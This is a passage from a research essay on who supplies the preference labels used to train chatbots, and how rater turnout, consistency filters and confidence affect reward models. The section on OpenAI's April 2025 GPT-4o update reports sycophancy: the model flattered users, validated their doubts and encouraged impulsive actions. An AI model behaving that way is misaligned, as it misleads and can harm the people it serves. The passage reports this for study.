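AI models also supply preferences. Toloka, which sells data labelling, reports in *Claude models explained* that Anthropic uses its constitution, a published statement of principles for Claude, to help generate synthetic conversations, answers and preference rankings. In the original version of this method, a model revised its answers according to written principles and then produced preference labels for reinforcement learning.

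AI labels reduce each rater's share of the feedback. If a model supplied nine out of ten labels, a rater who gave 4% of the human labels would have given 0.4% of the total. But the people who write the principles the model follows would gain influence, because their wording would guide every comparison it made. This is also influence through writing, but the developer's staff would have more of it than any rater.

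### Power users in a volunteer project

OpenAssistant was a public project to build an open alternative to the proprietary datasets behind chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered them in the role of the assistant, and rated and ranked one another's messages. They produced 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings.

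That averages about 34 ratings per volunteer, but a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. Köpf and colleagues thought the dataset probably over-represented these users' values and interests. The site encouraged heavy use by awarding points for completed tasks and publishing daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

Good writers had a separate advantage in OpenAssistant. Its reward models were trained on rankings of answers that people had written, so a volunteer who wrote well could supply the top-ranked answers. The points system added to this advantage by giving extra points to answers that other users ranked highly. But writers could gain influence this way only if other people liked their answers, since answers that nobody preferred, however articulate, would have served as examples of what the model should avoid.

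The organisers also limited one enthusiast's influence on any single ranking by having several volunteers rank the same answers. The project merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds an overall order from the majority's choice between each pair. Other volunteers could therefore outvote a power user on each item, so power users gained influence mainly by voting on many items. Most InstructGPT comparisons lacked this check because they had only one rater.

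The project advertised a survey on its channel on the chat platform Discord, and 270 people answered. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The respondents were only 2% of the 13,500 volunteers, and Köpf and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer. The survey therefore describes the volunteers as a whole poorly. It may better describe the people who supplied most of the labels, because they were the most likely to see it.

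### Who presses the buttons

Few chatbot users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons under an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks, using the logs of 372 randomly chosen developers who had each made more than ten requests. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Those ratings came from about 120 of some 6,300 conversations. Even if each of the 120 involved a different developer, about two thirds of the developers in the sample rated nothing in nine weeks.

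Feedback rates vary a great deal with the product and how feedback is requested. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes a public chatbot from Meta, and *Sounding Board* describes a voice chatbot for Amazon's Alexa that asked for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation.

| Source | Conversations with a rating |
|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues (optional buttons, 2025) | 2% |
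| *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) (optional buttons) | 19% |
| *Sounding Board* (2018) (users asked for a score) | 43% |

In Meta's case, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sounding Board's high figure suggests that asking users directly for feedback brings in many who would otherwise stay silent, although the products and their users were also very different.

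Even with 43% of conversations rated, the missing ratings could change the average substantially. Rated conversations averaged 3.65. If all the unrated ones would have received a 1, the true average would be about 2.1, and if they would all have received a 5, it would be about 4.4. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the ratings alone where the true average falls between them.

Some measurements compare people who rate with people who don't. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022), a chatbot offered to tell 760 users a story about itself, and 70% accepted. Only 307 of the 760 rated the conversation. Judging by the published counts, about 44% of those who accepted left a rating, compared with about 32% of those who declined. Those who accepted also gave higher ratings on average.

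People who accepted the chatbot's story made up 70% of users and 76% of those who left a rating, so they were modestly over-represented. They also gave higher ratings. Agreeing to hear a story is a sign of willingness to engage, which differs from confidence or skill with words.

Users of Meta's chatbot gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so nearly half of all reactions were negative. Paid raters judged about 6,200 of the messages that drew no reaction and considered 82.5% of them good. Users seem to have reacted disproportionately to bad messages, unless they were harsher judges than the paid raters.

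Users who don't rate an answer often have an opinion of it, too. Nam and colleagues had an AI model classify the tone of each message that developers sent after an answer. It found sentiment in about 8% of all turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the model's classifications matched theirs 75% of the time.

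Developers who stopped using the assistant in the second half of the study had tended to write more negative messages in the first half. The correlation was weak (0.15), and Nam and colleagues did not claim that frustration made people quit. But if unhappy users are more likely to leave, later feedback comes disproportionately from people who were more satisfied to begin with.

Many people have mundane reasons for not giving feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 people about the feedback features in ChatGPT. Of the reasons given for not using them, 34.6% were not knowing about the option, 26.9% were a lack of time or interest, and 9% were not knowing how. These percentages imply that only 78 people answered the question, so most of the sample had probably given feedback at some point and may not resemble ordinary users. Still, a lack of awareness or time is a different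 barrier from doubting one's own judgment.

### User ratings in the GPT-4o episode

A developer can give a lot of influence to a signal that few users supply. If thumbs ratings determine 10% of the reward in training, the people who press the buttons control that 10% whether they are 30% of users or 1%. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used by hundreds of millions of people, after adding a reward based on thumbs ratings to its training. The update made the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI said it believed the added reward had contributed.

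On April 25 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the user ratings had probably amplified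 the problem, because such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's account doesn't support blaming the flattery on the kind of user who chooses to rate answers. The company described a tendency in the feedback that could have appeared even if every user had rated every answer. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it's also impossible to tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

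The decision to release the update shows more clearly whose opinions counted. OpenAI had let a small number of users try the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it. The company went with those results over the concerns of its own expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new version. Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its change of tone. None had specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no dedicated test for it before release.

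OpenAI later judged that, in this case, people whose job was to notice and describe problems had too little influence. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users interested in giving direct feedback. Both changes would give more say to people who are willing and able to explain what they think of a model, and the second would let them volunteer.

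## What rater-level datasets show about demographics, personality and consistency

Decisive raters gain an advantage as a group only if they tend to share a view. Researchers can check this only if they know who gave each label and have several judgments from each person, so they can distinguish a lasting preference from a mistake. Most preference datasets provide neither. Only one person judged each pair in Anthropic's public helpfulness data, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used datasets the same rater rarely judges the same answer twice.

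### PRISM and PluriHarms

Two public datasets come closer. The larger one, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background and wrote short statements about their own values and how an AI should behave. Each then held about six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the person scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the person that number.

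PRISM contains 68,371 scores, each linked to a participant's profile. It includes groups of about 300 people matched to census data for the United States and the United Kingdom. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole leaned White, Western and educated. Participants each had roughly the same number of conversations, so no few people could dominate the dataset the way the 20 most prolific workers dominated Anthropic's 2022 data.

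*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer people in more depth. Its 100 raters all scored the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), for 15,000 scores in total. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests, such as a question about which objects academic literature mentions most often in self-harm incidents. Since everyone scored every request, the raters can't have differed merely because they saw different ones.

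The PluriHarms raters also answered questionnaires about their values, moral outlook, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI, but none measured assertiveness or extraversion. The raters judged the harm of requests rather than answers, so their scores don't show which of two answers they would pick.

### How much a rater's background explains

Li and colleagues condensed the psychological questionnaires into three factors, added ten demographic traits, and tested how well these predicted the harm scores. The table shows the share of variation in the scores that each kind of information explained. The last column gives the typical prediction error, assuming the scores had a standard deviation of 30 points.

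| Information used | Variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.0 points |
| Rater traits | 2.3% | 29.6 points |
| Rater traits and combinations of them | 6.9% | 29.0 points |
| Features of the request | 27.3% | 25.6 points |

Raters who had encountered more toxic content online, or who used social media more, tended to give higher harm scores. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. But all these factors together barely improve predictions of a rater's score, while knowing that a request involves harm to a child improves them a good deal.

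Even the 2.3% of score variation attributed to the traits may be too high. Thirteen meaningless traits assigned at random to 100 people would, on average, "explain" about 13% of the differences between them. If lasting differences between raters made up 15% of all the variation in scores, random traits would explain about 2% of the total, close to what the real traits explained. The statistical model for traits also allowed for some requests being more harmful than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others. It therefore treated one strict rater's 150 scores as 150 independent pieces of evidence, which makes the traits' effects look more statistically certain than they are.

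In PRISM, model rankings differed between participants in different places. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced widely different rankings of the top ten models.

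Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also let samples of PRISM participants choose one model for everyone. When 100 White Americans chose instead of a representative 100, the population as a whole did at least as well, but non-White participants did worse, which a developer checking only average satisfaction would have missed.

Knowing about individual raters, rather than groups, has also helped less than one might expect. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later. They had trained two versions of a Llama model. Both learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and one also learned a separate profile for each person. Participants compared both versions with the original model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they scored the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original, and the personalised version only 1.5 points higher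 than the pooled one.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reached a similar result by trying to predict which of two answers a PRISM participant would score higher. Adding personal information, such as the person's stated priorities or past ratings, improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11 points. People differed in lasting ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste well.

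If most taste is shared, giving some raters too much weight will make little difference to most answers. But a slight bias in the ratings can still have a large effect once training optimises for those ratings, and raters' backgrounds may matter most on disputed questions, which make up a small part of ordinary use.

### When one person rates the same thing twice

Asking whose preferences count for more only makes sense if preferences are fairly stable. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by using software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By their count, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

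The PRISM median of 56.4% looks much too high. Ghafouri and colleagues list only 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM, less than one for every two participants, and 136 of these (19.9%) were inconsistent. A rater with one or two pairs can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so the median must come from a larger set. Their robustness checks use a set of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent.

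That larger set seems to consist mostly of pairs of different answers to the same message. Chen and colleagues counted 7,978 PRISM conversations with an average of 3.7 scored opening answers each, which makes roughly 40,000 such pairs. A participant who gave one model's answer 80 and another's 40 was doing what the study asked, so the 19.9% is a better estimate of how often people contradicted themselves.

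The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, only three of which Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning. In each of the remaining four, one request was worse than the other, so different scores could be correct. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Even some of those differences may be reasonable. Two of the requests asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one included the words "ignoring alarms". The most extreme rater gave that version 100 and the other 0, but the wording also affected the group as a whole, whose average scores were 80 and 65.

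PRISM also contains cases in which someone scored exactly the same answer to the same message more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these with a gap of at least 15 points and judged what had probably gone wrong:

- In 25 cases there was little to have a preference about. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- In 14 cases the person could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way. A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.
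- Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for an answer that merely repeated the user's message. The same person had also given it a 1.
- One case looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

These proportions cover only the 44 inconsistent cases and depend on how the researchers interpreted each one. But they suggest that many unstable scores come from items raters have no reason to care about, and a developer could reduce the number of such scores by not asking people to rate greetings.

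The returning participants in *PRISM-X* were inconsistent within a single sitting. After talking to four models, they ranked them and scored them out of 100. They ranked the model with the highest score first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet their general opinions were steady, with 92% agreeing that the description of a good AI they had written two years earlier still reflected their views.

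### Using the ends of the scale

Survey researchers use the term "extreme response style" for the habit of choosing the ends of a rating scale. A rater with this habit looks decisive but can look unreliable under a fixed 15-point test.

Suppose an emphatic rater spreads scores across the whole scale, with a standard deviation of 30, and a cautious rater stays near the middle, with a standard deviation of 10. They are equally consistent relative to their spread, because the random error in each rater's scores has a standard deviation half as large, 15 points for the emphatic rater and 5 for the cautious one. If the errors are normally distributed and each rater scores an item twice, the emphatic rater's two scores will differ by 15 points or more 48% of the time, and the cautious rater's 3% of the time.

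Ghafouri and colleagues repeated their count with a threshold based on the spread of each rater's own ratings. In a wider set of 3,000 PluriHarms pairs, 37% counted as inconsistent with the fixed threshold, 31% with a threshold of one standard deviation and 15% with two. The drop is partly due to the stricter test, so it doesn't show how many people the fixed threshold had misclassified.

A developer's choices can therefore raise or lower an emphatic rater's influence. Someone who uses the whole scale gains influence if training turns large gaps between scores into large margins. But the same person may be among the first removed if the developer filters out people whose repeated scores differ by a fixed number of points.

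Kirk and colleagues warned that scores from PRISM's slider are harder to compare between people than rankings are. To address this, Chen and colleagues divided each participant's scores by that person's usual spread. This prevents people from gaining extra influence by giving extreme scores, but it also removes the difference between someone who feels strongly and someone who just tends to use the ends of the scale.

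### Consistent raters and harsher verdicts

The best-known results from Ghafouri and colleagues concern what would happen if a developer favoured consistent raters. They come from another measure, because PluriHarms has too few near-identical pairs to rank its raters. Three AI models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. Then, for each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

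inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

The ratio is near 1 if a rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across randomly chosen requests, and near 0 if the rater scored everything in the theme about the same. Dividing by the variation in the rater's own scores on the random sets keeps the measure from penalising people for using the whole scale.

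The half of the raters with the lower ratios scored content 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. The correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65, which is strong for this kind of data. In this case, raters' consistency was related to how harmful they judged content to be.

Removing the less consistent half of the raters would raise the average by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the effect as a shift of more than 13 points, but their 13.2-point figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves, and the average for everyone lies midway between them.

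Their other headline result is that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 requests scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Filtering out inconsistent raters therefore flipped 11.3% of verdicts. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11.

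An effect of 11% is still large for a choice that can look like routine quality control. The choice improves the verdicts only if the consistent raters are right. The consistency measure gives reason to doubt that they are, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe requests, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme.

Suppose five requests on one theme range from mild to severe. One rater scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If each rater's scores across all 150 requests have a variance of 800, the first rater has a ratio of 0.02 and counts as extremely consistent. The second has a ratio of 1 and looks no better than random, even though their scores rise with each increase in severity.

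A rater can count as "consistent" on this measure by condemning everything on a subject. The link between consistency and harsh scores may be partly arithmetic, because scores crowded near 100 have little room to vary. But blanket judgments are also a form of decisiveness, so the result still suggests that a consistency filter would give decisive raters more influence and make the model stricter.

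Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which raters would be inconsistent. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and the three psychological factors explained almost nothing. Among the yes-or-no traits, being female was associated with the largest difference, 0.044, on a measure where the typical ratio was a little under 1. The PRISM data showed the same pattern.

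Their model also divides the variation in inconsistency by source. About 11% came from lasting differences between raters, 51% from differences between themes, and the remaining 37% from neither. A rater who is inconsistent about financial advice may be consistent about child safety. A developer who gives each rater a single reliability score treats reliability as a fixed trait, even though most of the variation has other sources.

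Favouring consistent raters can therefore change a model's behaviour without favouring any personality type or demographic group that the questionnaires could identify. The analysis included only 97 people, so it could have missed small effects. Nobody measured assertiveness, so assertive people might still be more consistent than others.

### Personality and preferred assistants

In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether different types of people like different models. They used a questionnaire, the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, to sort 32 university students into four personality types. Each student used either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which, for four tasks, including analysing a table of loans and writing a poem. After each task, the students rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

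"Rationals", described in the questionnaire as analytical and strategic, gave GPT-4 an average of 4.3 and Claude 3.7. "Idealists", described as imaginative and guided by values, gave GPT-4 an average of 3.6 and Claude 4.4. Across all four types, the models were almost level, at 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude. If these differences between types are real, the makeup of a rating pool could decide which model looks better.

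The sample is too small to establish that personality types differ in which model they prefer. Only four students of each type used each model, and no one used both, so a difference between types could come from one or two students who rated harshly. For Rationals, the gap between the models was 1.31 standard deviations, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 2.8, which includes zero, or no preference.

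Keirsey types also sort people into categories, although most traits vary by degree. Yunusov and colleagues acknowledged that the Big Five, which places people on five continuous scales, is more precise, but said it would have needed a much larger sample. The Big Five would also be better for studying assertive raters, since psychologists usually treat assertiveness as part of extraversion, one of the five traits.

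*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict a person's choices from their Big Five personality traits. An anxious traveller, for example, might prefer a three-hour layover to a 45-minute one. But AI generated the 1,200 preferences to fit particular traits, so the dataset can't show how strongly personality shapes real preferences.

Zhao and colleagues checked some of the material with 15 people who had taken a personality test. When questions matched their strongest trait, they favoured the option written for that trait 91% of the time. This is modest evidence that the traits correspond to real tastes. It would be stronger if people with the opposite trait had rejected the same options. The questions were also about things like travel and films, not the style of an AI's answers.

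### Signs of hesitation

Questionnaires and repeated ratings give only indirect evidence of how sure raters were when they chose. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of doubt in how raters read. They blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, and recorded every movement. Three of the study's 300 raters judged each of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

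Raters reread something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they ended up choosing. This rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Raters went back and forth between the two answers in about 18% of trials, and this was more common among those who disagreed. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315.

Difficult pairs would produce this pattern even if hesitant people gave labels as good as anyone else's. When two answers are equally good, even a decisive person may reread them, and people will disagree more often about which is better. Most participants reread in some of their ten trials and not in others, so rereading depended at least partly on the item. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three people can make the same mistake.

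The differences were also small. On average, raters who disagreed moved between the prompt and the answers 2.56 times and those who agreed 2.42 times, a gap of about a seventh of a standard deviation. De Langis and colleagues suggest that developers could flag people who reread repeatedly as possibly lacking confidence. But rereading was associated with agreement in their study, so a developer who gave these people less weight might be penalising careful raters.

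### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have measured raters' assertiveness and then traced how their labels affect a reward model. Existing studies each have part of the data this would require. PluriHarms includes psychological questionnaires but no choices between answers, PRISM includes scored answers but no personality test, and the mouse-tracking study includes signs of hesitation but only ten judgments per person.

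Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap with data from real projects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that the data available to outsiders don't reliably identify raters and usually omit how long they had been working, their workload and when they took breaks. Without those details about working conditions, a researcher could mistake a tired rater for a hesitant one.

PRISM's data could already be used to test whether articulate raters have more influence on a reward model. Its participants described their values, wrote instructions for an AI and commented on each conversation, in about 29 words on average. A researcher could grade this writing, train one reward model on everyone's ratings and another without the best writers' ratings, and compare how the two models score new answers. Repeating the test with the same number of people removed at random would show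 how much the scores change by chance.

Testing the effect of assertiveness would require a new experiment, because PRISM's participants worked alone and had nobody to persuade. Raters would take a personality test, then judge some pairs of responses privately and others after a group discussion. Separate reward models would be trained on the private and post-discussion labels. If the models trained on private labels fit assertive and unassertive raters' preferences equally well, but those trained on post-discussion labels shifted towards the assertive raters' original choices, the extra influence would have come from the discussion.

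## Experiments on whether confident or well-written raters judge better and sway others

If confident or articulate raters judge better than others, some of their extra influence is justified. Crowdsourcing researchers, who study how to get accurate work from people paid online for small tasks, have examined how raters' accuracy relates to their writing, confidence and personality. They have also let raters argue with one another and recorded who changed their minds. Nearly all the tasks had a correct answer, so the researchers could check who was right.

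### Complex writing and accuracy

Anthropic's researchers guessed in 2022 that good writers would also be good judges. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) had already tested a similar idea. Its raters read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a named person had lived in a named place. The rules were surprisingly complicated. For example, a national official counted as having lived in the country, but working somewhere didn't count as living there. In the main version, each rater answered, wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then switch answers.

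In an early prototype, bad arguments talked almost as many raters out of right answers as good arguments talked out of wrong ones. The team wanted to find people who could tell the difference, and settled on the complexity of their written justifications. They measured it with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, the school-grade readability formula that *Cicero* later borrowed:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

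"Roots rot in winter" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.7, while "Repotting during winter dormancy unnecessarily jeopardises the root system" has a grade of 19.4, although the advice is much the same. Shuffling the second sentence's words into nonsense wouldn't change its grade.

Raters justified their answers to five practice questions. Drapeau and colleagues called a rater "discerning" if at least four of the five justifications were more complex than the median.

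| Raters | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Gave answers only (51 people) | 59% | – |
| Justified and reconsidered (116 people) | 66% | 71% |
| "Discerning" raters among the 116 | 63% | 78% |

The raters who wrote complex justifications were no more accurate than the others at first, but they improved more when they reconsidered, by 15 points compared with 5. Drapeau and colleagues credited the filter with a 41% reduction in errors. That figure is the drop in these raters' own error rate after reconsidering, from 37% to 22%. The error rate for all raters after reconsidering was 29%, so the filter itself reduced errors by about 24%.

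People who rate a model's answers usually judge each pair once, without reading a counterargument. For that kind of work, MicroTalk gives no reason to put more weight on people whose writing is complex. The test sentences were also unusual, because the correct answer to every one was that the person had lived in the place in question. Someone who always said yes would have scored 100%, so the filter may partly have selected people willing to read a lot into a sentence.

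*Cicero*, by some of the same researchers, used mostly the same sentences. In pilot tests, the complexity filter had a limited effect and excluded many raters. The team replaced it with training that mixed quiz questions into the lesson and explained the answers. After this training, complexity did not correlate significantly with initial accuracy.

Complexity was a poor guide to first answers in both projects, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. They differ on whether complexity identifies people who reconsider well, and training could explain this. MicroTalk admitted anyone who got three of five practice questions right, so some raters may barely have known the rules, and a long justification could have been a sign that its writer had studied them. Drapeau and colleagues noticed that accurate raters tended to refer to the rules, while inaccurate ones wrote things like "He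 was president." In Cicero's experiment on these sentences, raters had to get every test question right, so complexity could not show who knew the rules.

Chance may also have played a part, because that Cicero experiment had only 50 raters. In a group that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

Asking raters for a reason may improve their judgments whether or not they write well. In MicroTalk, people who had to justify their answers gave first answers that were 7 points more accurate than those of people who only answered. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, tested a method that required no writing skill. Raters judged whether web pages were relevant to a search and copied two or three sentences from each page to support their judgment. Their judgments were more accurate than those of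 raters asked only for a rating, even when the researchers ignored the copied sentences. Experienced raters took 29 seconds per task when they had to copy sentences and 27 when they didn't. A developer can therefore encourage careful thought by asking every rater for a reason, without favouring the best writers or training on what they write.

### Talkative and reserved raters

Conversational style is separate from writing skill. In *Estimating Conversational Styles in Conversational Microtask Crowdsourcing*, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020) had 180 raters chat with a bot about themselves, abortion and gun control. Raters scored higher if they offered personal opinions, seemed keen to talk, typed fast, deleted little, and either kept to the topic or asked questions when in doubt. The researchers called the style of the 86 high scorers "involvement" and that of the 94 low scorers "considerateness".

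The raters then either looked up the middle names of famous people or copied out distorted letters, at one of three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Difficulty | Involvement style | Considerateness style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | Easy | 67% | 74% |
| Finding names | Medium | 54% | 50% |
| Finding names | Hard | 55% | 26% |
| Copying letters | Easy | 86% | 91% |
| Copying letters | Medium | 77% | 79% |
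| Copying letters | Hard | 63% | 36% |

The talkative raters did much better on the hard tasks and slightly worse on the easy ones. But only 30 people did each hard task, and the published averages imply that about 11 of them had the involvement style. The differences on the hard tasks were statistically significant individually (p = 0.045 and 0.021), but neither meets the threshold of about 0.008 set by a standard correction for six comparisons.

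The style score also depends partly on speed and self-correction. Someone at ease with English and a keyboard would probably look more "involved" and find it easier to search the web or copy letters. The experiment may therefore have measured how much fluent typing helps with such tasks, and it can't show that outspoken people are better at choosing between two answers.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

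In *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (2013), Oyama, Baba and colleagues asked 100 raters to identify the birds in the same ten photographs. Raters chose between two names for each bird and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. The more confident raters tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.455, so differences in average confidence accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Many raters were much more or less confident than their accuracy justified.

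A developer could use this information to give more weight to confident people, or to the labels each person feels surest about. Oyama and colleagues chose the second approach. They split each rater's confidence scores at that rater's own median, treating the upper half as sure and the lower half as unsure, so someone who always reports 90% confidence gains no advantage over someone who always reports 40%. They then used a statistical model to compare the raters' answers and estimate how informative each rater's confidence was.

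Suppose two raters each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and say they are sure of 50 answers. The first rater gets 42 of the 50 sure answers right (84%) and 28 of the 50 unsure ones (56%), so their confidence helps predict which answers are right. The second rater gets 35 right in each group (70%), so their confidence doesn't help.

With five raters per photograph, this method was clearly more accurate than a majority vote or a standard method that estimates raters' accuracy without using confidence. With 50 raters, a majority vote did just as well. In a second experiment, 42 raters answered yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. With an average of five answers per question, a simpler model that interpreted everyone's confidence the same way did best, perhaps because the raters' average confidence varied less.

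So confidence is most useful when labels are scarce, as they are in most preference data. But the model can learn whose confidence to trust only if several people judge the same items. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater each, so it couldn't have learned this from them.

Gadiraju (2017), in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, compared self-assessment with accuracy on a larger scale. He gave 2,000 raters 15 logic questions each, ranging from US fifth-grade to twelfth-grade level, and excluded 268 raters who failed attention checks. Among the rest, the least accurate quarter overestimated themselves by about 30 percentile points on average, while the most accurate quarter underestimated themselves by about 4.

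This pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, can occur even when the worst raters are no more confident than the best. Suppose every rater were equally confident and guessed that they were at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by an average of 47.5 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by an average of 27.5. In Gadiraju's results, raters' self-estimates differed less than their performance did, so weighting raters by those estimates would give the weakest more influence than their performance justified.

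Gadiraju also used self-assessment to select raters. In one experiment, 300 people judged whether five tweets were positive, negative or neutral, then guessed how many they had got right. To qualify, they had to get at least four right and guess their score to within one. Fifty of those who qualified then classified 30 more tweets with 94% accuracy. Another 50 people, selected only for getting at least four of the five right, were 78% accurate. The two groups had done about equally well on the first five tweets.

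The rule mainly excluded people who lacked confidence, although Gadiraju describes it as selecting people who assess themselves accurately. A rater who gets four or five out of five can't overestimate their score by more than one, so overconfidence couldn't disqualify them. The 40 people who scored well but failed the self-assessment must have underestimated their score by at least two. Some may have guessed correctly and known they were guessing. If so, confident raters would partly deserve more influence, at least among people who had already passed a test.

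The tweet experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. The self-assessment group had to respond to an invitation and come back for the main task, while the others started it immediately, so those who came back may have been more diligent.

A second experiment avoided this problem by letting all 100 raters continue directly to the main task, checking car adverts for hidden damage and suspicious mileage. The 64 raters who reached the required score on the first nine questions averaged 84% on the rest. The 49 of them who had also guessed their score to within one point averaged 90%, which implies that the other 15 averaged about 66%. Here, too, a rater could be disqualified for overconfidence only by getting exactly seven of the nine right and guessing nine.

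These experiments suggest that a rater's doubts can be informative when the rater might be wrong about a fact. It is less clear what to do with doubts about a preference. A rater who is unsure whether they prefer the flat houseplant answer or the hedged one may have judged both well and like them about equally.

### Personality and accuracy

Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, in *Worker Types and Personality Traits in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2011), studied 155 people who judged whether pages from digitised books were relevant to a search. The raters also answered ten personality questions, two for each Big Five trait. The same researchers reported on 263 raters in *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2012). The table shows each trait's correlation with accuracy, with an asterisk for statistically significant results.

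| Trait | 155 raters (2011) | 263 raters (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.19* | 0.24* |
| Conscientiousness | 0.10 | 0.21* |
| Agreeableness | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | No figure given |
| Extraversion | −0.11 | No figure given |

Even the largest correlation, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The studies are probably not independent, because 146 of the 263 raters worked under the same conditions as the earlier group and may be mostly the same people. The 2012 study also found that people who read books more often were slightly more accurate, while education made no significant difference.

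Extraversion, the trait that includes assertiveness, showed no sign of making raters more accurate. Among 155 people, its correlation with accuracy was −0.11, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.26 to 0.05. Outgoing raters might have been somewhat less accurate, and they are unlikely to have been substantially more accurate. However, the two extraversion questions asked whether people were reserved and whether they were "outgoing, sociable". Sociable people may not press their opinions on others, so these studies don't measure how accurate assertive raters are.

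### Who prevails when raters confer

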